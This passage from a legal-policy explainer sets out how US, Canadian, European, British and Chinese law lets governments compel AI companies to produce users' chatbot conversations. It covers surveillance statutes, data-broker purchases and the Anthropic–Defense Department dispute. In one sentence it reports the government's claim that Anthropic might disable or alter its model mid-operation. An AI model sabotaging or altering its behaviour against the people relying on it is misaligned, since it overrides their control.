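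The agency does not have to suspect the target of any wrongdoing. The court has approved collection about foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drug trafficking. ODNI estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025, 20 percent more than the year before. It says this is not bulk collection, because analysts must justify each target in writing. But no judge reviews those choices in advance.

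Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) wants the ChatGPT conversations of an engineer in Turkey who works on missiles. It would start with a "selector", such as his email address, which might also identify his ChatGPT account. The government could then send OpenAI a directive requiring it to help immediately. OpenAI could ask the secret court to change or cancel the directive, and the government could ask the same court to enforce it. The engineer would not be a party to the case and would probably never hear of it.

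Nobody outside the government and the company can tell whether this has happened. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* gives only a range, 0 to 249, for the total number of national security demands the company received in the second half of 2025.

### Whether AI companies are covered

The government can issue a directive only to an "electronic communication service provider". The 2024 amendments widened that term, but AI companies were probably covered already. *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that the older definition included providers of electronic communication services and remote computing services, the two categories in the Stored Communications Act. If Pfefferkorn is right that AI companies fall into at least one of these categories, Section 702 covers them.

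The secret courts look at each service separately. In 2022 an unnamed company persuaded the surveillance court that one of its services fell outside the definition, and the appeals court agreed the next year. *FISC-R Rules that Unnamed Company Is Not Subject to FISA Section 702* (2023), by ZwillGen, a law firm that advises technology companies, says the appeals court asked whether the service itself lets users send or receive communications. A company could therefore have to hand over messages from its email product but not data from another.

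Congress responded in 2024 by extending the law to any other service provider with access to equipment used to send or store communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly fit that description. The Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, argues that almost any US business does, since most have phones and routers.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (Congressional Record, 2024) says the new wording is meant to cover only the type of service in the secret case, which The New York Times identified as a data center for cloud computing. The Justice Department promised to apply it that way. But the statute's wording is much broader and does not include this limit, and a later administration could abandon the promise.

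Courts may decide that chatbots fall outside the Stored Communications Act, as Judge Corley's ruling in the Tumbler Ridge cases suggests they might. The Act would then not restrict what AI providers may disclose, but the wider definition would still bring them under the law that forces providers to help intelligence agencies.

### How agencies collect and search Americans' messages

Agencies may not target Americans under Section 702, but they collect what Americans write to a foreign target. Usually only one person types into a chatbot, so the engineer's chat log would reveal fewer Americans than his inbox, unless he pasted in their messages or let an AI agent read his mail. Since 2024, the law has also banned collecting messages that merely mention a target, so agencies could not collect an American's conversation with Claude just because it mentioned the engineer.

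After collection, analysts can search the stored messages for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant, but they need a specific factual basis to expect that the search will find foreign intelligence. FBI staff must also write down their reasons and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The Bureau used 7,413 such search terms in 2025, up from 5,518 in 2024. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, gives a figure of 119,383 for 2022. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together reported another 7,724 search terms in 2025.

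Courts disagree about whether these searches need a warrant. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that a 2019 opinion of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, and a 2024 trial court ruling in the same case support requiring one, while the surveillance court has rejected a warrant requirement. The trial judge still refused to exclude the evidence. Few defendants get to raise the issue. The government must notify defendants before using FISA evidence against them, and it did so in 12 criminal proceedings from 2023 to 2025, but none of those notices involved Section 702.

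### The 2026 lapse

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. House Republican leaders failed to pass either a five-year renewal or the 18-month one President Trump wanted, so Congress extended the law to April 30 (Michigan Public, 2026). A second short extension followed after the Senate declined to take up a three-year bill from the House (The Washington Times, 2026). On June 11 the House rejected another extension. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support had collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to lead the intelligence office temporarily.

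The law lapsed on June 12, but collection continued. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that directives remain binding until they expire and that companies obeying them are still protected from lawsuits. The surveillance court reportedly gave its latest one-year approval in March, which would let collection continue until March 17, 2027. Some lawmakers feared that companies would stop cooperating while they challenged directives in court. The companies would probably lose, because the surveillance court enforced a directive in 2008 after an earlier surveillance law had expired.

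If Congress does nothing, after March the government will generally need an order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would protect many of the foreigners whom agencies now target only for what they may know. Two Republican committee chairs have urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. Officials say that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress meets. More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate. As of November 18, negotiators had not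 decided whether the defense bill would include the renewal.

### Why foreigners abroad have little protection

Congress is mostly debating searches for Americans' messages. Even if it required a warrant for those searches, agencies could still search for the Turkish engineer's messages without one.

The Constitution also gives him little protection. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without a warrant. The Court read "the people" in the amendment as covering those who belong to the national community or have other substantial connections with the United States.

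The engineer's chats are stored on a server in the United States, while the homes in that case were in Mexico. That difference may not help him, because the Court relied on who the person was as well as where the search took place, and appeals courts have allowed warrantless collection inside the United States when the target is a foreigner abroad. Being a paying customer of an American company would probably not be a strong enough connection to the country. A 2022 executive order requires US agencies to protect everyone's personal information and lets people in qualifying countries file complaints, but a president can revoke it without asking Congress.

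### National security letters

A national security letter is a demand for records that the FBI issues without a judge's approval. The FBI can use one to get records about Americans as well as foreigners, but the records must be relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. Depending on the statute it cites, the FBI can get phone and internet account records, credit reports or financial records. It cannot use a letter to get content, which includes prompts, answers and uploaded files.

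There is some dispute about what else a letter can obtain from an online service. ODNI lists "electronic communication transactional records", which might include the times of a user's sessions. But in 2008 the Justice Department's lawyers read the statute as covering only a customer's name, address, length of service and phone billing records. OpenAI's description, "limited information about a user's identity", is closer to that reading. The statute applies to communication services but does not mention remote computing, so a company that is only a remote computing service could argue that the FBI has no power to send it a letter.

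Even a name can help investigators who already have an anonymous chat. The FBI can forbid the company to tell the user about the letter if a senior official certifies that disclosure could cause certain harms. The company can make the government defend that secrecy in court.

### Buying what a warrant would otherwise reach

Data brokers collect information from apps, websites and other companies and sell it to advertisers, insurers and government agencies. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought phone location data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for the purchase. The NSA later acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet connections. In a 2022 report, advisers to the Director of National Intelligence warned that data for sale now included sensitive facts about nearly everyone, the kind agencies could once get only by targeting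 a particular person.

Agencies argue that they conduct no search when they buy data any other customer could buy, because the broker sells voluntarily and the user agreed to an app's privacy policy. The Stored Communications Act generally bars a communications company from giving customer records to the government, but lets it give non-content records to a private buyer. That buyer can then sell them to an agency, because the Act usually doesn't cover brokers.

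*Chatrie* weakens the agencies' argument but does not defeat it. If phone users keep a privacy interest in location data that a company holds, the company should not be able to waive that interest by selling the data, just as a hotel clerk cannot consent to a search of a guest's room. But police in *Chatrie* compelled Google to hand over data that it did not sell to the public, and the government can reply that people cannot reasonably expect privacy in data that advertisers buy every day. That reply is weaker if users don't know about the sale, and weaker still if the government is one of the main customers. No known court decision has settled the question since the ruling.

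Some AI conversations have already entered the commercial data market. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension with more than six million users, was copying their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. The extension's privacy policy said that it shared browsing data with an affiliated data broker. Because the extension read the text inside the user's browser, OpenAI's promise to demand a warrant would not have protected that copy.

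Advertising is a less direct source of information about AI conversations. OpenAI says it does not sell conversations to advertisers or let advertisers read them. But a company that advertised only to people asking about bankruptcy could guess that anyone who clicked had asked about it, and sell that guess. No agency is known to have bought AI conversations, though the law does not generally require agencies to announce their purchases.

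### When a model does the reading

Intelligence agencies have long collected more than their staff could read. If each of the 349,823 targets in 2025 produced 100 messages a day, reading them all at 30 seconds per message would take more than 36,000 people working eight-hour days. Agencies therefore had to choose which messages to open, which gave some protection to everyone else whose messages they had stored. An AI model can read every message, translate it and summarize what each person seems to believe or plan.

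The rules on searching Section 702 data were written for analysts who type in a name. Restore the Fourth's *Why Bother “Querying” FISA Databases When You Can “Prompt” Instead?* (2026) points out that an analyst could instead ask a model for every message likely to contain evidence of terrorism. Because the request names no American, it might not trigger the special rules on searching for Americans, even though the answer could include many Americans. Restore the Fourth, a campaign group, wants each use of a model on an American's messages to count as a search that needs a warrant.

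The group goes too far when it suggests that nobody would have to log or justify such a prompt. Any search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, whether or not it names an American, and a very broad prompt might break that rule. But the extra approval that FBI staff need and the published totals both depend on whether a search uses terms that identify Americans, so the totals could fall even as a model examined more Americans' messages.

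An agency might also argue that a machine's reading invades nobody's privacy until a human sees the result. A defendant could answer that courts should treat an AI analyst like a human reader, just as the Supreme Court treated automatic telephone equipment like a human operator in *Smith v. Maryland*.

Human labor would still impose some limit. If a model wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the 35 million daily messages in the example, it would produce about 35,000 false leads a day. An agency would need a large staff to check them all, and if it acted without checking, it would investigate many innocent people.

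### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

In early 2026 this use of AI became the subject of a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic was already a major supplier to the department, and its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes Claude as the only frontier AI model on the department's classified systems. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human involvement.

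Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a February statement that the company supported foreign intelligence work, but he objected that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Hours earlier, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had written on X that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and that it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

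These statements conflict less than they seem to. According to New York Times reporting quoted by Restore the Fourth, the department wanted to analyze commercial bulk data on Americans, including location and browsing records, while Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on material collected under FISA. Anthropic was objecting to analysis that officials considered legal. An official who believes that buying data involves no search can sincerely say that the department would never break surveillance law. Anthropic's position was also less strict than it sounded, because FISA material includes many Americans' messages.

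On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defense contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued in California on March 9, calling these actions an "unlawful campaign of retaliation", and filed a separate petition with the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Government lawyers responded that refusing contract terms is not protected speech, and that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation.

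Each side won an early ruling. In March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April the Washington court refused to suspend a related designation under a different statute while it considered the case. By late June Anthropic had asked the district court for judgment in its favor. MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026) reported that civil liberties groups backed the request, arguing that privacy law lags decades behind the technology. The lawsuits concern how the government punished Anthropic, so even a complete victory would not make it illegal to analyze purchased data with AI.

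OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Sam Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance, but the first terms OpenAI published allowed all lawful uses and defined the limits largely by existing law. Critics noted that existing law permits the purchases Amodei had described. A few days later OpenAI announced new wording that barred intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through the use of commercially acquired personal data. The company also said the NSA and other defense intelligence agencies could not use its models under the contract without a further agreement.

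The revised terms cover purchased data more clearly than the first ones did. They still depend on words such as "intentional", so they may not protect Americans who turn up in a search aimed at foreigners. The people whose data the department analyzes are not parties to the contract and probably could not enforce it. The department and OpenAI can also change it without asking Congress or a court.

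## How other countries protect such records and compel companies to produce them

In Canada and most of Europe, people keep their right to privacy in information they give to a company. Courts there generally treat a government demand for the company's records as an intrusion, and ask whether it was lawful, necessary and proportionate (no more harmful to privacy than its purpose justifies). Suspects in these countries can therefore avoid most of the American argument about whether typing a prompt counts as sharing it.

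Police in these countries can still get chats, and some of their governments have powers over technology companies that US authorities lack. No court outside the United States is known to have ruled on when the state may demand a chatbot log, so lawyers must infer the rules from cases about text messages, internet accounts and phones.

### Canada's rejection of the third-party doctrine

Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms prohibits unreasonable searches. Canadian judges, like American ones, ask whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, but they are more willing to find one when a company holds the information. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), police had found an IP address that someone was using to download child abuse images. Without a court order, they asked the internet provider for the customer's name and address, and the provider supplied them. The Supreme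 Court of Canada held that the request was a search because those details would link a particular person to particular online activity, and it recognized anonymity as a form of privacy. The customer's contract with the provider was relevant but not decisive.

Ten years later the Court protected the IP address itself, by five votes to four. In *R. v. Bykovets* (2024), Calgary police investigating fraudulent purchases from a liquor store had asked the store's payment processor for the buyers' IP addresses. The majority called an IP address "the key to unlocking a user's Internet activity" and said police needed legal authority to get it. The dissenting judges saw no reasonable expectation of privacy in an IP address. York University's *R v Bykovets* contrasts the decision with the US third-party doctrine. American investigators can get both IP addresses and names from an AI provider with a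 subpoena.

Canadian courts also protect content held by a company. McCarthy Tétrault's *Supreme Court of Canada rules text messages can attract a reasonable expectation* describes *R. v. Jones* (2017), in which police used a production order to get a suspected gun trafficker's texts from the phone company Telus. The Supreme Court held that Jones had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the texts, but that the order was valid. Canadian Lawyer's *SCC rulings weigh in on privacy of text messages* reports that the Court also held that collecting delivered messages from a provider is not an interception, so police did not need wiretap authority. The same rule would probably apply to saved AI chats.

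In *R. v. Marakah* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada let the sender of text messages object to a search of the recipient's phone. It reasoned that police were seeking "the electronic conversation itself", wherever a copy was kept. The tenant's sister, whose email about her illness ended up in an AI agent's log, might therefore be able to object to its use in a Canadian court, though probably not in an American one.

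To get a chat log, Canadian police would normally apply to a judge or justice of the peace for a production order. Under the existing test, set out in the standard form in the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (2026), an officer must swear to reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or will commit an offence and that the company holds data that will be evidence of it. This is close to probable cause, so a Canadian suspect's main advantage over an American one is that the requirement does not depend on an unsettled constitutional argument or a company's policy. *The changing landscape of privacy in the digital age*, by the law firm Burnet, Duckworth & Palmer, includes generative AI companies among the businesses that should take note of *Bykovets*.

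A Canadian court may still admit evidence that police obtained by violating the Charter. Judges weigh how serious the police misconduct was, how much it affected the defendant's rights, and society's interest in a trial. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial for Bykovets, but in Spencer it admitted the evidence despite finding a Charter violation, because police had reasonably believed they were acting lawfully and the charges were serious.

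### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including every EU member, the United Kingdom and Turkey. Article 8 protects private life and correspondence. A government may interfere with them only "in accordance with the law" and when "necessary in a democratic society" for a purpose such as preventing crime. The law must also be clear and include safeguards against abuse, so a vague statute can fail Article 8 even if police had a good reason for using it.

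*Benedik v. Slovenia* (2018) resembled *Spencer*. Swiss police passed on an IP address from a file-sharing network, and Slovenian police got the subscriber's details from the internet provider without a court order. The government argued that Igor Benedik had exposed his IP address to anyone on the network. The Court held that he could still expect his identity to remain private, and found a violation because Slovenian law was unclear and offered virtually no protection against abuse.

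The Court has accepted much broader surveillance by intelligence agencies. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), its Grand Chamber ruled that states may intercept communications in bulk if they have safeguards at every stage, starting with approval by a body independent of the government. Britain's old system failed because a minister approved the warrants, the applications did not list the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts could search for a named person without prior approval within the agency.

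In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that people living outside Britain could complain under Article 8 when British agencies intercepted and searched their messages in Britain. An engineer in Turkey could therefore bring such a complaint, but he would have little chance of invoking the Fourth Amendment against the NSA.

*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) is the most important of these cases for companies that store conversations. Russian law required messaging services to keep all messages for up to six months and data about them for a year, and to help the security service decrypt the messages. In 2017 the security service ordered Telegram to help it read the messages of six terrorism suspects who used end-to-end encryption, where only the people in a conversation hold the keys. Telegram refused, saying it could not comply without weakening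 encryption for everyone. The Court ruled that both the blanket storage and the decryption duty violated Article 8. Russia had left the Convention system in 2022, so the ruling had little practical effect there. But other governments can expect the same objection to a law that makes AI providers keep everyone's chats in case police want them.

A demand for one suspect's chat log would therefore need a clear legal basis, a legitimate purpose, a proportionate scope and effective protection against abuse. A judge's approval is the safest way to meet the last requirement, although the Court has not demanded it for every kind of record. The Court leaves the admission of evidence largely to national law. In *Khan v. United Kingdom* (2000), it found that a secret police recording had violated Article 8 but that using the recording to convict the defendant had not made his trial unfair.

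### EU limits on storing and using data

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has gone further in limiting what companies must store. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU law requiring phone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's calls, messages and locations for between six months and two years. The law did not cover the content of messages, but the Court found that the records could still reveal very precise details of people's private lives. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it ruled that national governments could not require similar blanket record-keeping to fight crime.

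Governments objected that investigators cannot request records that no longer exist. In 2020 the Court allowed general retention for a limited time during a serious threat to national security, and retention targeted at particular people or places to fight serious crime. It has been more lenient about IP addresses, because an address may be the only clue to who committed an offence online.

The Court also limits who may approve access. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), an Estonian case, it held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to authorize access to a suspect's phone location and call records. In *Landeck* (2024), Austrian police tried to unlock a man's phone after customs officers found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel addressed to him. The Court did not limit phone searches to serious crimes, but it required prior approval from a court or an independent body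 except in justified emergencies. The same requirement should apply when police search a phone for ChatGPT conversations.

A chat log reveals at least as much as the records in *Prokuratuur*, so police in the EU will probably need approval from a judge or an independent body, and will have to show that the request is necessary and proportionate. But the retention cases do not apply directly to chatbots. They interpret a directive on services that carry communications between people, which probably does not cover a chatbot that only answers its user. A user could still rely on the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

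### British notices and the Apple dispute

The United Kingdom is bound by the European Convention and has some of the strongest surveillance powers of any democracy. Its Investigatory Powers Act 2016 defines a communication to include signals passing "between a person and a thing", which fits a chatbot conversation well. Intercepting content normally requires a warrant issued by a minister and approved by an independent judicial commissioner. To obtain saved chats, police could instead ask a judge for a production order under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. They would generally have to show reasonable grounds to believe that someone had committed a serious enough offence and that the chats were likely to be of substantial value to the investigation.

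Under section 253 of the 2016 Act, the government can also give a company a technical capability notice. This requires the company to be able to comply with warrants, if necessary by removing encryption that it applied itself. Officials still need separate authority to obtain anyone's data. The minister must first consult the company and consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. The company needs permission to reveal that it has received a notice. Under a 2024 amendment, a company that asks for a review of a notice must not make changes during the review that would reduce its ability to help.

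The best-known notice concerned iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple normally holds keys that let it read much of what customers store there. A customer who turns on Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys on their own devices, so Apple cannot read most of the data even with a warrant. In early 2025 newspapers reported that the British government had ordered Apple to maintain access. Apple withdrew the feature from British users that February (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

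Apple challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. The campaign group Privacy International had filed its own claim that March with another group, Liberty, and two individuals (Privacy International, *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*). In August the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. Six weeks later the Financial Times reported that the British government had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple began a second in July 2026 (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026).

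Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson wrote to the tribunal that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US vice president and attorney general about the dispute, but had forbidden it to discuss further details with Congress.

On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice. Officials had argued that confirming the notice would damage national security, but the judges found that adversaries would learn nothing from it that they could not learn elsewhere. The judges did not publish the notice or decide whether it was lawful. The parties expect a hearing on the substance in the first half of 2027. The anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that users outside Britain could still turn on Advanced Data Protection as of November 21.

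The government said after the ruling that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help. Liberty (2026) calls it an order to break encryption, and cites an estimate by the consumer group Which? that about 40 million people in Britain use iCloud. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company that must always be able to read its customers' files cannot offer encryption that prevents it from reading them.

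A similar notice would change little for today's mainstream chatbots, because the companies can already read the chats they store. It would matter more if a provider adopted confidential computing or another design that kept the company from reading users' chats. The government might also try to use a notice to make a provider build a live feed of an AI agent's steps.

### Canada's lawful-access bills

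Canada's government has been seeking comparable powers since June 2025, when it introduced Bill C-2. That bill would have let police demand basic information about a customer from almost any business without a judge's approval. After strong objections, the government introduced a revised version, Bill C-22, in March 2026. The House of Commons passed it in June. The Senate passed it with amendments on December 3, so it has returned to the House and is not yet law.

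The first part of C-22 covers access to data. Under the version the House passed, police without a judge's order could ask a telecommunications company only whether it serves a particular customer or account. An AI provider would probably not count as a telecommunications company. To get names, pseudonyms, account numbers and device details, police would need a judge's order, but they would only have to show reasonable grounds to *suspect* an offence, a lower standard than the one for content. A judge could also authorize police to request such details from a foreign company. The bill makes clear that police can receive and act on information that a company lawfully volunteers. OpenAI now promises to volunteer such information about credible threats.

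The second part covers what companies must be able to provide. It applies to any "electronic service", including one that involves creating, storing or processing information, so it covers AI providers. The government could make rules for classes of "core providers", or the public safety minister could order a single company to develop particular capabilities. The Intelligence Commissioner, an independent official, would have to approve such an order. The order could last up to two years, and the company could not normally disclose it.

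Core providers could also have to keep metadata (data other than content). This duty was not in C-2, according to Geist (2026), a University of Ottawa law professor and critic of the bill. C-22 originally capped retention at one year, and the House cut the cap to six months. The rules cannot require a company to keep content, web browsing history or social media activity. An AI provider might therefore have to keep the times and IP addresses of a temporary chat for up to six months, but not the prompts.

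In a briefing, the Government of Canada (2026) emphasized that the bill's second part creates no new authority to obtain information, only a duty to be able to comply with existing orders. That is accurate, but how much those orders reveal depends on what a company can produce. In *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part I*, Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026) argue that Canada needs a lawful-access regime and call the bill both long overdue and contentious.

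Most of the dispute is about encryption. The bill excuses a company from requirements that would introduce a "systemic vulnerability", which roughly means a credible risk of unauthorized access to the data of people who are not under investigation. A company also has to decrypt data only if it supplied the encryption and has what it needs to undo it. Geist (2026) observed in *Is Compromise on Encryption Possible?* that police complain these provisions add little to what they can already get, while nearly two dozen technology companies and industry groups say the provisions put every user at risk.

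Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, argues that systems built for surveillance are difficult to secure. The anoni.net community's *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026) describes Citizen Lab's evidence. The US National Security Agency tested telephone switches built to meet American wiretap requirements and found a security flaw in every one. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, later broke into US wiretap systems. This evidence is about telephone networks, but an AI provider that built a channel for police access would face a similar risk.

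On the last day of debate, the Senate rejected an amendment that would have stopped the second part of the bill from being used to weaken encryption. Senator Tony Dean argued that the amendment would erode police powers, and also that it was unnecessary because the bill did not affect end-to-end encryption. Asked whether both could be true, he answered, "I obviously believe it can." *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026) reports this exchange and also that the government opposes an amendment the Senate passed, which would require ministers to be satisfied that every obligation they impose is necessary and proportionate. Without that amendment, ministers would have to consider the effects on privacy and cybersecurity but could still impose an obligation they had not found proportionate.

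### Orders to redesign a product in the United States

The US government has no general equivalent of a British capability notice. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone carriers to build in the ability to wiretap, but it excludes "information services". Geist notes that this category includes electronic messaging, and it probably includes chatbots too.

Investigators have instead relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order under the Act that required a telephone company to help install a pen register. The company already used such devices, and the order did not burden it much.

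In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino shooters. Apple objected that the government was forcing it to create a dangerous tool. The FBI dropped the request after someone else unlocked the phone, so no higher court ruled on it. A magistrate judge in New York had meanwhile refused a similar request, noting that Congress had considered giving the government that power but had not done so.

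An AI provider would therefore have a serious objection if it had to write substantial new software to give investigators a live copy of an agent's log, but no appeals court has settled whether that objection would succeed.

### China's duties to assist and to verify users

China's constitution protects the privacy of correspondence but lets police and prosecutors inspect it for state security or criminal investigations. Police can usually demand electronic evidence from a company with a notice approved within their own agency, without going to a judge. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. Under the Cybersecurity Law, companies that run networks must give technical help to the police and state security agencies and keep certain network logs for at least six months.

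Chinese users also have little anonymity. Since January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis", which includes AI-generated text, have required services to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or national identity number. If police know a prompt but not who wrote it, a Chinese provider would normally have a verified identity to give them, while an American provider may have only an email address.

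China's 2023 measures on generative AI prohibit providers from unlawfully keeping prompts that identify a user or unlawfully giving them to others. But if a provider discovers that someone is using its service for illegal activity, it must act against the user, keep records and report to the authorities. This duty is broader than OpenAI's published policy on violence, which covers credible and imminent threats. The Chinese duty covers illegal activity in general, and Chinese law treats some political speech as illegal.

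Commentators disagree about how much the intelligence law adds in practice. It refers to cooperation "in accordance with law", which suggests some limit. But Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party, so a company would have little chance of defeating a demand it thought went too far. The same demands may cover foreigners' conversations with a Chinese company's chatbot if the company stores them in China. Foreign police would have trouble getting those conversations, because China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval.

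### American orders abroad and foreign orders in America

The US Stored Communications Act did not make clear whether an American warrant covered data on a foreign server. Microsoft fought a warrant for emails stored in Ireland up to the Supreme Court, but Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act. A company subject to US jurisdiction must now produce data that it possesses or controls, wherever the data is stored. A US warrant can therefore cover a European user's chats even if the company moves them to a data center in Frankfurt. The GDPR, however, generally recognizes foreign orders for personal data only if they rest on an international agreement, so the company may face conflicting duties.

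The CLOUD Act also lets the US government make agreements with other countries so that their authorities can send orders directly to American companies. Without such an agreement, the Stored Communications Act generally bars companies from giving content to a foreign government. Under an agreement, an order must concern a serious crime, rest on specific and credible facts, and be subject to review by a judge or other independent authority. It may not target Americans or people in the United States. It must also identify a specific person, account, device or similar target, which should rule out a foreign reverse warrant to identify everyone who typed a certain prompt.

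Britain's CLOUD Act agreement with the United States took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. The United States has also negotiated with the European Union and Canada, but no agreement with either is known to be in force. In late 2024 the Justice Department told Congress that Britain had sent American companies more than 20,000 requests in about two years, nearly all under its Investigatory Powers Act and mostly for wiretaps, while US authorities had made 63. The CLOUD Act bars these agreements from requiring companies to be able to decrypt data, but Britain can try to impose that duty under its own law, as it did with Apple.

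Since August 18, 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let a judge in one member state send a European Production Order directly to a service provider's office or legal representative in another. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the issuing authority must be able to make a similar order in a domestic case. If the order seeks content, the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, with exceptions for certain terrorism, child abuse and computer crimes. Prosecutors can approve orders for subscriber details without a judge.

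The provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety or to critical infrastructure. Authorities can also order it to preserve data for 60 days and can extend the order by another 30. Countries must be able to fine a company up to 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaches. Denmark does not take part.

### A user in Lyon and a company in San Francisco

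Suppose French police suspect a man in Lyon of planning an armed robbery there and want three months of his ChatGPT conversations. If they can lawfully seize and search his phone, they may not need OpenAI's help. Otherwise, they have several possible ways to get the conversations.

| Route | Who approves | Likely time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request to OpenAI | Nobody, for the request alone | Days | OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent for content |
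| Mutual legal assistance treaty | French authorities, then a US judge | About ten months on average, by a European Commission estimate | Slow, and needs probable cause |
| European Production Order | A French judge | Ten days | May not cover chatbots, and may conflict with US law |
| CLOUD Act agreement | An independent authority in the requesting country | Days or weeks | France has no such agreement |

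Police would probably begin with a preservation order, so that the suspect could not delete the chats while they prepared their case. A French judge could then issue a production order, since armed robbery easily meets the three-year threshold. The order would go to the office or representative OpenAI has designated in the EU, probably in Ireland, where it bases its European business. The issuing country must normally notify authorities in the receiving country of an order for content, and they can then refuse it. French authorities could skip this step because the suspect lives in France and the crime took place there.

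OpenAI might first argue that the regulation does not cover ChatGPT. The regulation covers communications services, internet naming services, services that let users communicate with each other, and services that store or process users' data if storage is a "defining component" of the service. French authorities could argue that storage is a defining component of ChatGPT because users expect it to have saved history, uploaded files and memory. OpenAI could respond that people use ChatGPT to get answers and that storage is incidental. No court is known to have decided the point.

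The company could also object that complying would violate the Stored Communications Act. It would have to explain the conflict within ten days. If the French judge still wanted the chats, a French court would weigh factors such as the interests American law protects and the case's connections with each country. Here the suspect, the crime and any victims are in France, so the court might well uphold the order. OpenAI would then risk a European fine if it refused and liability in the United States if it complied.

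That conflict would disappear if American courts decided that the Act does not apply to chatbots, a possibility raised by the ruling that unsealed the Tumbler Ridge chats. OpenAI's Irish company might also be able to produce the records without breaking American law, depending on which company controls them and how far the Act applies abroad.

Under the treaty route, the French request would go through the US Justice Department, and an American judge would have to find probable cause before issuing a warrant for the chats. The suspect would get the protection of an American legal standard, although he has never been to the United States. Under the production order, he gets a French judge's review instead. French authorities must also tell him that they obtained his data, though they can delay this to protect the investigation. Once told, he can challenge the order in a French court.

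## Are AI providers uniquely powerful surveillance points?

AI providers hold some of the most revealing records a government can demand from a company, but they are not yet uniquely powerful surveillance points. Governments send far more requests to Google, Apple and Meta, even after adjusting for each company's number of users. The better reasons for concern are that requests to OpenAI are growing quickly and that agents will greatly increase the amount of data it holds.

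### Watching, cutting off and resisting

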